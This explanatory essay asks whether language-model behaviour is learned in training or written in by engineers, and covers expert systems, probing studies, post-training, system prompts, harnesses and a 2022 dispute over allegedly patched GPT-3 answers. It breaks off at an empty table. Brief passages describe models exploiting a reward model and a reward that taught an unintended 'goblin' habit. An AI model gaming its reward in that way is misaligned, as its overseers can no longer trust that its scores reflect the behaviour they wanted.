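# Do language models learn their heuristics and world models, or do engineers write them in?

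## What rules, heuristics and world models are

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by predicting one small piece at a time. Such programs answer questions about medicine, geography or chess, often correctly, and people disagree about how they do it. One question is whether the ability came from training on data or from rules that engineers wrote. Another is whether the program uses many local shortcuts or holds some representation of the situation it is answering about. These questions are separate, because a model can learn crude shortcuts from data. People often confuse them by assuming that engineers must have added any crude shortcut and that anything learned must be deep.

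### From random numbers to a language model

Engineers do write the program that makes a language model, and it can be short. *microgpt*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, fits everything needed to train and run a small model into 200 lines of Python, and Karpathy considers anything beyond that a matter of efficiency. The 200 lines cover a set of documents, a tokenizer (code that cuts text into tokens, which are usually words or fragments of words), a network architecture similar to that of OpenAI's early model GPT-2, code for computing gradients, an optimizer that uses the gradients, and two loops, one for training and one for generating text.

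A network's architecture determines which arithmetic operations it performs and in what order, but not the values of its parameters, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters, according to Transformer's article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. The parameters all start out random, so an untrained network produces noise.

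Training changes the parameters in small steps. The program takes a passage from the documents, feeds the opening tokens through the network, and gets back a probability for every token that might come next. It then looks up the token that does come next and computes a penalty, the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that token. A probability of 0.5 for the right token costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. For a whole passage x₁, x₂, … the loss is

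L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ),

where θ stands for all the parameters together. Calculus gives the gradient ∇L, which records for each parameter whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. The optimizer then moves every parameter a little way in the direction that lowers it:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

with η a small number that sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent in its simplest form. Engineers repeat it over an enormous quantity of text, and they call this first and largest stage pretraining.

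The training code contains nothing about grammar, anatomy or the capital of France. If the finished model correctly completes "The capital of France is", the parameters that produce that answer got their values from the training updates. Engineers still influence the answer by choosing the documents and the architecture. Before release, they also add post-training on example answers and ratings, and usually a system prompt, which is text the model reads before the user's message.

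### Expert systems, where people typed the knowledge in

Builders typed the knowledge into an earlier generation of AI programs called expert systems, which aimed to reproduce a specialist's judgement in a narrow field. The classic case is MYCIN, which a Stanford team began in 1972 to advise physicians on antibiotics. It had about 600 if-then rules, according to IEEE's *Medical expert systems*. In *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, its makers divide an expert system into a knowledge base, which holds the rules, and an inference engine, which chains them together. MYCIN's engine mostly worked backwards. To find out whether C was true, it would find a rule "if B, then C", look for a way to establish B, find "if A, then B", and then ask the physician whether A was true.

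William Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* prints one of these rules, number 543. It applies when a patient with bacterial meningitis is taking corticosteroids and the evidence about the organism is only circumstantial. The rule lists candidate organisms with a weight for each: 0.4 for E. coli, 0.2 for Klebsiella pneumoniae. People also supplied the weights. Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, worked with two Stanford physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline. The physicians stated rules at their meetings, and Shortliffe used a working prototype to show them the consequences.

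Engineers could reuse this procedure for other diseases. Edward Feigenbaum's *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) describes PUFF, a program for diagnosing lung disorders. Its engineers took MYCIN, removed the rules about infections, kept the engine, and added 55 new rules, which they got from one lung physiologist by going through 100 cases with him. On 150 further cases, the program's diagnoses agreed with the expert's about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and how strictly one counted a match. The work took under 50 hours of the expert's time. According to Feigenbaum, no medical textbook contained the rules, and he thought that experts in general know more than they can readily state. This also limited the method, because expertise that doctors could not put into words never got into the program, as Transformer observes.

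The origin of the rules in a system like MYCIN is hardly in question. A physician who typed WHY during a session got back, in English, the rule the program was evaluating. A parameter in a language model can't be read as a rule. It is one number among billions, and the code that adjusted it doesn't specify what it does.

### Three terms

An engineer-written rule is an instruction or piece of code, written by a person, that determines or influences what a system does in specified cases.

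A heuristic is a simple, local procedure that gives right answers on many inputs without representing the whole situation. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* illustrates this with a safe that has three dials. Trying every combination is an algorithm, and it is certain to open the safe eventually. Listening for the tumblers to drop is a heuristic, which is much quicker but may fail. The paper also uses the phrase "judgmental rules, or heuristics", as if the two terms meant the same thing. They nearly did in MYCIN, because every heuristic in it was a rule that somebody had typed. A trained network can have heuristics that nobody wrote as rules, and I suspect much of the present confusion comes from the older usage.

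"World model" is harder to pin down.

 Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who collects several definitions in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, describes the human kind as compressed models of how parts of the world work, which people can run in their heads and which capture causes. She also passes on a scale by Jacob Andreas of MIT, with the solar system as its example:

- A lookup table holds stored answers to a fixed list of questions.
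- A map can give the planet nearest the Sun, but not where that planet will be tomorrow.
- An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, gives positions at other times. It can't help with how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier.
- A simulator that computes gravitational forces can answer that as well.

Mitchell thought that language models had something like maps and perhaps something like orreries, but at the time she knew of little evidence for detailed causal simulation.

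Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a less demanding definition, which they also state formally. They define a world model as an internal representation of the current state of some domain, which the network uses to produce its output. A state is everything about a situation that matters for what can happen next, such as the position on a game board. The network does not have to simulate what actions would do. The domain can be tiny, so a network may have a world model of one board game and nothing else.

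### Origin and content vary independently

Two possible origins and two kinds of content give four combinations, and real systems fill all of them.

| | Shortcut | Model of a domain |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers wrote it | MYCIN's rule about tetracycline and age | DENDRAL's rules for a mass spectrometer |
| Training produced it | "Ruler means malignant" in a skin-lesion classifier | The board position inside a network trained on Othello moves |

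The tetracycline rule told MYCIN not to prescribe that antibiotic to a patient under eight. The reason, as Clancey explains, is that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. None of this was in the program. Looking back, Clancey (1993) recalled that in 1975 he knew what every word of the rule meant and still couldn't see why it was correct, which made him wonder how MYCIN could understand it. A doctor who knows about the teeth can decide that a deadly infection matters more. The rule by itself gives a program nothing to weigh. (Physicians are not always better off: Clancey found that they very often could not justify rules that they believed and followed.)

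Engineers can also write a model of a domain by hand. DENDRAL, a Stanford program older than MYCIN, helped chemists work out molecular structures from the output of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks up a sample with high-energy electrons and measures the fragments. In a foreword to a book on MYCIN, Allen Newell notes that DENDRAL used if-then rules to model the instrument. Its successor, Meta-DENDRAL, learned rules of the same form, so a list of if-then rules may have been written by a person or learned by a program.

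The skin-lesion classifier learned an unintended shortcut. Researchers trained a neural network to sort photographs of lesions into benign and malignant, and it did well on photographs like those in its training set. In that set, however, lesions photographed with a ruler were more often malignant, and the network "inadvertently 'learned' that rulers are malignant", in the researchers' words, which Mitchell quotes. *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018) reported the case. A later review, *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, cites it beside a similar one, in which surgical markings on the skin raised a model's melanoma scores and led to more false alarms.

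No engineer wrote any code about rulers. Gradient descent reinforces whatever lowers the loss, and a ruler was useful evidence in those photographs. Mitchell's other examples are similar. A program that had learned to play the video game Breakout failed when researchers moved the paddle up or down by a few pixels, and a language model that seemed able to judge whether one sentence implied another was relying partly on how many words the two shared. So a rigid or silly error is poor evidence that somebody hard-coded the behaviour.

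The remaining combination is a learned world model. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, without giving it any prior knowledge of the rules. They found a representation of the board in the network's internal numbers. Kenneth Li, the lead author, writes in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* that the designers of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, built in the rules and the structure of the board, whereas the Othello network received only lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C4".

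One system can mix these categories. AlphaGo combined human-written rules with learned play. Li and colleagues think many networks may use both a world model and assorted heuristics, and they interpret later work on the Othello network that way.

### Perfect answers without a model

Perfect predictions don't show that a system has a world model. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts every next board position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves so far in a table. It would never make a mistake, but they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

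Tic-tac-toe has nine squares and players can't reuse a square, so there are fewer than a million possible sequences of moves, and an ordinary computer can store them all in a table. Suppose X takes the centre, O takes a corner and X takes the opposite corner. If X had played the same two squares in the other order, the position and everything that could follow would be identical. A program that represents the state of the board treats the two cases as one. The table has a separate row for each, and although both rows contain the same answer, a program that relies on the table can't use one row if somebody deletes the other.

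A network can't store a complete table for larger games. Li's group chose Othello partly because it has too many possible games for a network to memorise. A network can still score well through partial memory and shortcuts if the test resembles its training data. To tell whether it is using these or a world model, researchers have to change the test or examine the network's internals.

### Looking inside a network

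Li explains the methods with a parable. Two friends play Othello indoors, calling out their moves, while a crow sits outside the window where it can't see the board. After many games the crow starts calling out moves too, and nearly all are legal. It might have picked up common sequences, or it might be following the game. Then one of the players finds two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, arranged to match the current board. He moves some of the seeds, and the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

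Finding the seeds corresponds to using a probe. As a network processes an input, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a simple function that researchers train to read a chosen fact from those activations, such as whether a given square is black, white or empty. It has to be simple because a powerful probe could work out the position from the moves by itself, and researchers would learn little about the network from its success.

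A probe can find information that the network never uses, so researchers also run interventions, in which they change the activations and check whether the output changes as they predicted. Li and colleagues give the example of a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Its developers found a unit whose value tracked the sentiment of the text. When they held that unit at zero, the network wrote negative continuations, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive ones.

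In the random-initialisation control, researchers make the same measurement on an untrained copy of the network. Random parameters scramble an input but don't necessarily destroy the information in it, so a probe can do fairly well even there. The Gradient reports that the probes got 26.2% of squares wrong on the untrained Othello network and 1.7% on the trained one. The difference between the two error rates is what training added.

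Comparing a trained model with an untrained copy helps show where a heuristic or world model came from, because both copies run the same engineer-written code and only one has been trained. The other evidence of origin comes from records of how people built the system: its source code, rule files, training data and prompts. Probes, interventions and tests on inputs unlike the training data, where a shortcut is more likely to fail, mainly show what the system contains. They don't show whether it was learned or written in. For example, a probe could find a board position inside a game-playing program whether the program learned to represent it or a programmer put it there.

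## What engineers write into a deployed language model

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a trained network with several layers of text and code around it. People contribute at every stage of building it. They occasionally write statements about the world, but more often they choose texts, rate answers or write code that passes data around. The model has to interpret instructions written in English and may get them wrong, whereas code runs exactly as written. The table lists the stages in order and gives a way to test each contribution by removing it.

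| Stage | Is it a rule about the world? | What puts it into effect | How to test it by removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and tokenizer | No | Code | Change it and train again |
| Choice of data | No, though the texts are full of claims about the world | Code filters the texts, then gradient descent | Train again without the filter |
| Example answers and ratings | Only where a single answer happens to state a fact | Gradient descent | Compare with the model before post-training |
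| Written principles | Mostly rules of conduct | Gradient descent, on material made from the principles | Compare with a model trained without them |
| System prompt | Sometimes | The model interprets it | Ask the same question without the prompt |
| Tools | Sometimes, in a tool's code or data | Code, once the model calls it | Switch the tool off |
| Output filters | No, they concern which exchanges to allow | A separate classifier | Run the same network without the filter |
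| Harness | Rarely | Code | Run the same model in another harness |

### Network, tokenizer and data

Architecture code does the same arithmetic whether the text is about kidneys or chess, and a model's behaviour can change a great deal without engineers changing that code. For example, OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on the unchanged architecture of GPT-3 (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

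The tokenizer affects answers more visibly. A common word often reaches the network as a single token, so the network doesn't receive its letters and has to learn the spelling from the training text. Engineers who choose such a tokenizer make spelling harder to learn without writing any rule about it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 briefly describes the models' training data. The company used public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. Its engineers removed duplicates and filtered the rest with classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories.

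Filtering the training data can change what a model produces without giving the model any instructions. Ngo and colleagues (2021), cited by Ouyang's group, wrote a set of trigger phrases and deleted the documents that a language model was likely to follow with one of those phrases. A model trained on the remaining documents wrote less harmful text but was slightly worse at modelling language. Few people can afford to repeat this test on a large model, because it requires retraining.

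### Example answers and ratings

Pretraining produces a network that continues web pages, which is a different task from answering people helpfully. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, to help train InstructGPT to do the second task. The training procedure had three steps, each with its own dataset.

1. Contractors wrote answers to prompts, some of which they had made up and others of which customers had submitted. This dataset had about 13,000 training prompts. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the answers by supervised learning, so GPT-3 learned to reproduce them token by token.
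2. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers that models had written. OpenAI used the rankings to train a separate network, the reward model, which gives an answer a score.
3. The last dataset had 31,000 customer prompts and no human labels. The language model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

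The reward model learns from pairs. If a contractor preferred answer A to answer B for prompt x, the loss is

−log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and r is the score. When the reward model puts A two points above B, the loss is 0.13. When it puts A two points below, the loss is 2.13, and gradient descent pushes the scores the other way. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 such pairs. In the final step OpenAI also penalised the language model for moving too far from the version trained on the contractors' answers, since a model can otherwise find answers that the reward model overrates.

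This process has no equivalent of MYCIN's rule 543. The contractors followed written instructions but agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and the average influence of many thousands of judgements shaped the network.

InstructGPT and GPT-3 share an architecture, so researchers can measure what the human data added. Contractors preferred the large InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The test prompts came from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training, so repeating the contractors' answers would have done little to improve the results. This is relevant to the 2022 claim that staff were rewriting GPT-3's answers by hand.

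Some of the improvement seems to have come from bringing out abilities that GPT-3 already had. People preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when Ouyang and colleagues added a few well-chosen examples to the start of GPT-3's prompts. InstructGPT could also answer questions about computer code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although the human data contained very little of either. GPT-3 could do these things too, with more careful prompting.

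OpenAI soon did this on a larger scale. It hired hundreds of people to show an early ChatGPT how to respond, rate its answers and correct its mistakes, according to The New York Times' *The Secret Ingredient of ChatGPT Is Human Advice*.

Ratings can also teach a habit that nobody intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". A reward meant to encourage playful language had been giving higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. When OpenAI compared answers to the same problems with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", the answers with those words scored higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

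OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins also increased without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI's explanation is that the model generalised the style, and engineers then trained it on some of its own answers, which reinforced the habit. People wrote the reward and the Nerdy prompt, but nobody wrote a rule about goblins.

### Written principles as training signals

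Anthropic also trains its models on material made from a written statement of values, which it calls a constitution. The company published a new version in January 2026 and explains in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude uses the document to produce synthetic training data. This data includes texts that help a model learn the constitution, conversations where it might be relevant, answers in line with it, and rankings of possible answers. The rankings serve a similar purpose to those made by OpenAI's contractors. The 2026 system card also mentions paid workers who choose between answers and try to provoke bad ones.

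Most of the principles engineers write into a deployed model concern its conduct. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) describes a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, though some hard constraints remain, such as a ban on helping with bioweapons.

Training a model on a document that people wrote blurs the line between writing something in and training it in. Before Anthropic published Claude's constitution, a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that was not in its system prompt. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, reports that Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training. People wrote the principles, and gradient descent stored much of the text in the model's parameters. The published constitution runs to over 35,000 tokens, more than ten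 times the length of Opus 4.5's published system prompt.

A model that can recite a principle won't necessarily act on it. Anthropic trained Mythos 5.1 towards the constitution and found that it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. Anthropic also has a "helpful-only" version of the model without safeguards, and outside evaluators test versions with and without harmlessness training. Comparing these versions measures the effect of removing the safety training as a whole, but can't isolate the effect of the constitution.

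### Rules in the system prompt

Developers come closest to typing in rules, as MYCIN's makers did, when they write the system prompt. The clearest examples correct a known weakness. In 2025, Anthropic's prompt for Claude included this instruction for counting: "It explicitly counts the words, letters, or characters by assigning a number to each" (Willison, 2025). Another instruction required Claude to quote every premise of a classic puzzle word for word before answering, in case the user had changed one.

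The counting rule supplies only a method. To number the letters of a word, the model has to know how the word is spelled, which it learned in training.

Drew Breunig, who writes about system prompts, sees such lines as hot fixes, or quick repairs to a product already in use. In *Claude's System Prompt* (2025), he describes the counting rule as a way to foil a common "gotcha". The rule was gone when the next Claude came out, and Breunig thinks Anthropic had almost certainly moved the correction into post-training (*Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions*, 2025).

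More recent rules show how mixed a prompt can be. These come from Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), whose text is in English despite the title:

- If a user asks about medicine for a child and Claude can't find the product's label, it "doesn't give a number from memory".
- "A prompt implying a file is present doesn't mean one is".
- Claude should refer people with eating disorders to one named helpline instead of another, because the other has permanently closed.
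- Claude should avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward".

Only the helpline rule supplies a fact about the world. Anthropic's medicine rule includes a reason, that a small error can harm an infant, but no doses. MYCIN's rule on tetracycline, by contrast, contained the medical decision but not the reason for it.

Developers also add facts to the system prompt that a model lacks or gets wrong. Willison (2026) reports in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that Anthropic had to state in the 4.6 prompt that Donald Trump was the current president. The model's training data ended too early for it to be sure, and it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election, so without that line it would deny that he was in office. Anthropic dropped the line for 4.7, whose training data was more recent.

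In *Claude 3.7 System Prompt*, lennxa passes on Askell's advice for writing these prompts. The writer collects messages that the model handles wrongly by default, finds wording that fixes them, looks for messages where the model misapplies the wording, and repeats. A rule in a prompt is therefore fair evidence that a model once did the opposite, but weaker evidence of why. nilenso's *Weird system prompt artefacts* collects odd instructions from coding agents, including one from the company Cursor insisting that its model is not GPT, Grok, Gemini or Claude. nilenso guesses that many models pick up a famous chatbot's name from their training data, and presents its explanations as conjectures.

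A rule in a prompt affects the output only through the model's response to it, whereas MYCIN applied a rule whenever its conditions held. The prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a rule against excessive praise such as "You're absolutely right", but nilenso reports that the praise continued.

Models can also take an instruction too literally. Anthropic used to specify one search for a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research. For Fable 5.1 it wrote instead: "Use as many tool calls as needed to answer well, and no more." Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, suspects that newer models had been sticking too closely to the numbers. He also mentions a user who got terrible slides from Fable until he deleted a good part of his instructions for making them.

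The system prompt is the simplest stage to test because its text is easy to delete. OpenAI added a rule to the prompt of its coding agent, Codex, after finding that GPT-5.5 also had the habit of mentioning goblins. Willison quotes the rule in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures", unless they are clearly relevant. OpenAI then published a command that starts Codex without the rule, for users who want the habit back.

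Anthropic's models allow a similar comparison. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the prompt used in the Claude apps does not apply to the API, the service through which programmers send requests directly. The system card reports that the safety instructions in the claude.ai prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. However, API requests can also include hidden text. When Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API, it answered correctly, even after he had supplied his own system prompt.

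### Tools, filters and the harness

A tool is ordinary software that a model can call, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes. When the model calls a tool, code executes the call and returns the result as more text for the model to read. Willison asked Claude Opus 4.7 to list its tools, and it named 23, including ones for weather, sports data and web search.

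The text that a search tool retrieves can contain the whole answer, so a correct reply about tomorrow's weather is little evidence of what the network has learned. An incorrect reply may also come from retrieved text. In July 2025 xAI reported that its model Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the web because it had none, and picked up a meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". The company changed the prompt so that Grok would not trust outside sources about its identity. Asking the same question with the search tool switched off would have shown whether the name came from the search or from the network.

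Engineers place output filters between the model and the user. Comparing Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1 comes close to testing a model with its filters removed, because the two have identical parameters. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone, with classifiers that block certain requests in biology and cybersecurity, and provides Mythos, with looser safeguards, to vetted customers. If Fable blocks a question about a virus that Mythos answers, the difference comes from the safeguards, not from what the network knows. With Fable 5, Anthropic passed flagged questions to another model, so a user could be reading a different network's answer. Anthropic said this affected under 5% of sessions.

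The harness is the program that runs the model in a loop, stores its memory and carries out its tool calls. Engineers often split this work between code and the model. In 2026 OpenAI gave Codex a command for setting a goal. Code runs the loop until the goal is complete or a budget runs out, and inserts written reminders, while the model judges whether it has reached the goal. The prompt for Cursor's agent includes bookkeeping that a programmer could have enforced in code, such as an instruction to reread a file before editing it if the model has not opened it within its last five messages.

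### Gary Marcus's case that these systems are partly symbolic

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks need help from symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules, as MYCIN did. Combinations of the two are called neurosymbolic. After Claude Code's source code leaked, Marcus pointed in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* to a 3,167-line file at its centre. He describes much of the file as one big IF-THEN conditional, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He thinks Anthropic wrote it because a language model alone is too erratic at exact pattern matching. He also counts the use of code interpreters as neurosymbolic, because a symbolic system then does part of the work.

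This seems right as a description of the product, because people wrote those branches and a computer executes them. Marcus is also right that a system's success can't all be credited to its network. If a chatbot uses a code interpreter to multiply two long numbers, its correct answer isn't evidence that the parameters can do the multiplication. The choice of harness can also change a model's test score considerably, as it did on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3.

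Engineers can write a harness, the software that runs a model and its tools, without writing in the knowledge a task requires. Suppose a user asks Claude Code to repair a program that predicts tides. The harness can open files, run tests and start another attempt when the tests fail, and it would take the same steps for a payroll program. The model has to supply the knowledge of tides and of likely mistakes in the code. A code interpreter reliably applies the rules of its programming language, but if the model writes the wrong formula, the interpreter will compute the wrong tide.

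PUFF's engineers could likewise reuse MYCIN's inference engine, but they still needed a new knowledge base about lungs. A harness is more like the engine than the knowledge base. In Claude Code, the model's parameters hold most of what a knowledge base would. The comparison is imperfect, because a system prompt can contain facts and a search tool can fetch them.

Marcus goes further and says that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling (larger models and more data). A count of branches can't establish that. One would have to run the same model without the harness and a weaker model inside it, then compare the results, which Marcus's post doesn't do.

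The best-known objections to his programme concern whether engineers should build hybrids at all. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told Nature that adding a "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". He holds that general methods with a lot of computation usually beat attempts to build in human thinking. Yann LeCun, another prominent researcher, has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Even if both are right about the best way forward, Claude Code still contains hundreds of hand-written branches.

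In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus calls the neurosymbolic approach a starting point, not a panacea, and still wants developers to add world models. He doesn't claim that those hand-written branches amount to a world model, so on his account they don't explain whatever grasp of the world a language model has.

### What the documents leave out

The published record of system prompts is incomplete. In April 2026 Willison described Anthropic as the only major laboratory that publishes the system prompts of its chat products, and even Anthropic omits the tool descriptions. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) found that Fable 5.1 had rules for ending abusive conversations that were not in its published prompt. He learned about them by asking the model, and a model's account of its own instructions is not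 fully reliable.

Even a complete record would list only what people added, not what the model learned from it. OpenAI had access to its own rewards, prompts and training data and noticed the goblins in November 2025, but it traced them only after releasing GPT-5.4 some months later. It had to compare large numbers of the model's answers to find the source. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training.

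A similar question remains about the letter-counting rule, which was in Anthropic's prompt for one version of Claude but not the next. If Breunig is right that post-training replaced the rule, the newer network may have learned to spell a word out before counting, or it may have memorised the answers to popular examples, and the prompts don't show which.

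## Two cases in which engineers were suspected of patching answers

Outsiders can rarely see what a company has changed in a model. If a bad answer suddenly becomes a good one, they may suspect a patch, meaning a reply or routine that engineers added for that particular question or task. Two such suspicions drew wide attention, one about GPT-3's answers to common-sense questions in 2022 and the other about chess. People outside OpenAI could test both to some extent.

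### Gary Smith and the overnight answers

Gary Smith, an economist at Pomona College, published an article on 3 January 2022 with some of GPT-3's foolish answers. He had asked it four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed. Two answers were yes, one was "That depends. Do you have a TV?" and one was a sensible no. On 18 March he asked twice more and got the same sensible no both times. He had also asked why the number of times Donald Trump tweeted "great" was correlated with the temperature in Pyongyang three days later. He got eight silly answers in January, including one about the price of krill, but in March GPT-3 always answered that there was no known reason.

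Smith tells the story in Mind Matters' *The AI Illusion* (2022). He had read about InstructGPT's contractors and inferred that they were cleaning up GPT-3's answers by hand. On 18 March he made up some new questions and told one of his sons that the contractors would probably fix the bad answers soon.

The next day the answers had changed. GPT-3 had been noncommittal about whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, but now it recommended the match. Four other answers, about sour milk in grape juice, quarterbacks lying down before they throw, and using random numbers to predict elections or to grade students, had also gone from evasive to direct. GPT-3 had first explained that a banana is easier to catch than an angry cat because it is smaller, and that a box is easier to catch because it is larger. Now it explained that the cat is agile and the box doesn't move.

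Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, repeated the claim on his blog under a headline about "an army of humans" fixing GPT-3's answers. Several commenters objected, including a former OpenAI employee who co-wrote the GPT-3 paper. An OpenAI spokesperson told Katyanna Quach, a reporter at The Register, that "OpenAI does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers". Smith then wrote that he had been mistaken, and Gelman changed the headline and added a correction. But Smith still didn't understand how the answers had improved overnight.

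### Could it have been chance?

Some commenters thought that randomness had fooled Smith. A language model computes a score zᵢ for every possible next token, and the software then draws a token at random with probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is a setting called the temperature. Near zero, the software almost always picks the top-scoring token. At higher temperatures the same question can get quite different answers.

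The stairs question got one sensible answer out of four in January and two out of two in March. If the date made no difference, the probability that both March answers would be among the three sensible ones is 1/5, so the stairs question is hardly evidence of a change. Assuming that the January rate of one in four still held in March gives a lower probability, (1/4)² = 1/16, but four answers are too few to estimate a rate well. The Pyongyang question is better evidence. Smith doesn't say how often he repeated it in March, but if he got even three sensible answers after eight silly ones, the probability of that split would be 1/165 if the date made no difference.

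Chance is a worse explanation for the overnight changes. If p is the probability of a direct answer, the probability of an evasive answer one day and a direct one the next is (1 − p)p, which is at most 1/4. The probability that all five questions would change this way is at most (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand, assuming that the answers were independent and that Smith asked nothing else. If he had asked 20 questions, each with an even chance of a direct answer, he should have seen about five such changes and about five in the opposite direction. So chance alone could explain the results only if Smith had reported them selectively. He also recalled asking the question about grades repeatedly on both days and getting no variation within either day.

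### A new version of the model

OpenAI had changed the default model in its API between the start of January and March. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), dated 27 January, announced that the InstructGPT models were now the default, and Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) reported it the same day. Smith's old questions could therefore have got better answers without anyone at OpenAI having read them.

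OpenAI also released a version called text-davinci-002, and *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3* dates that release to 15 March. A commenter on Gelman's blog ran Smith's questions through this version and its predecessor, text-davinci-001. The older version gave answers like those of 18 March, and the newer one gave answers like those of 19 March. With the temperature at zero, which makes the results repeatable, the older version usually hedged more. The new version could explain the overnight changes only if the switch to it came after its release, between 18 and 19 March.

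This is the best explanation available, and the dates support it. OpenAI released text-davinci-002 three days before Smith made up his new questions, so its trainers couldn't have prepared answers to them. Some doubt remains because nobody established how Smith came to use one version on Friday and another on Saturday, and OpenAI could update a model without changing its name. But when Smith asked about random grades again on 28 March, the model gave another evasive answer. If someone had corrected the answer by hand, the correction would probably have lasted longer than nine days.

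Human answers were part of text-davinci-002's training. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes supervised fine-tuning on answers that people wrote and on model outputs that scored highly. An OpenAI reply under *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities* says the training data included text as recent as June 2021. The data therefore could not have included Smith's January article, though it could have included older collections of embarrassing GPT-3 answers.

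### Reruns and rewordings

One commenter asked the campfire question several times and got several answers. Some recommended a match, in varying words, and one was "You can start a campfire with either a match or a bat." If a programmer had stored a reply, the model should have repeated it word for word. These reruns are good evidence against a stored reply, but they don't explain Smith's results, since the answers he got had been consistent on each day.

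Another user asked about grape juice and sour milk many times, even at the highest temperature, and always got the same answer as Smith. This might suggest a stored reply, but text-davinci-002 also tended to repeat its answers to questions that nobody had complained about. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports that the model was generally much more confident and less varied in its outputs than the original GPT-3.

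Smith thought that rewording confirmed his theory. On 19 March he asked, "Is it better to use a box or a match to start a fire?" and was told that there was no definitive answer, although the campfire question now got a direct one. One would expect a patch not to extend to a similar question, but one would also expect this result from a model that had learned to answer directly only some of the time. Wording alone could change how directly text-davinci-002 answered "Are bugs real?", a question nobody suspected OpenAI of patching. In somebody else's test, about half the answers were straightforward, and adding a request to answer "clearly and concisely" raised the figure to over 95%.

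The grape-juice user also tried rewordings. The answer was still a clear no when sour cream replaced sour milk, but it became evasive when wine replaced grape juice. When the user asked whether to add sour milk "in order to improve taste", the answer ended with the suggestion that the mixture could be refreshing. The user concluded that people had directly supplied some of the answers. But a lookup keyed to the exact question would have failed on sour cream, so if people supplied an answer, the model had generalised from it a little.

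### Davis and Marcus try their old prompts again

In August 2020 Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, criticized GPT-3's common sense and made their test prompts public. If OpenAI had been patching famous failures, those prompts would have been an obvious place to start. The blogger Scott Alexander later tried six of the prompts that GPT-3 had failed, and got four correct answers, one questionable and one wrong.

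In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) object that a test of only old failures can detect improvement but not deterioration. Smith's March retest of his January questions has the same flaw. In June 2022, Davis and Marcus ran 80 of their prompts on text-davinci-002 at a temperature of 0.7. They counted an answer as a success only if it had no content errors and no serious style errors.

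| | Tests | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
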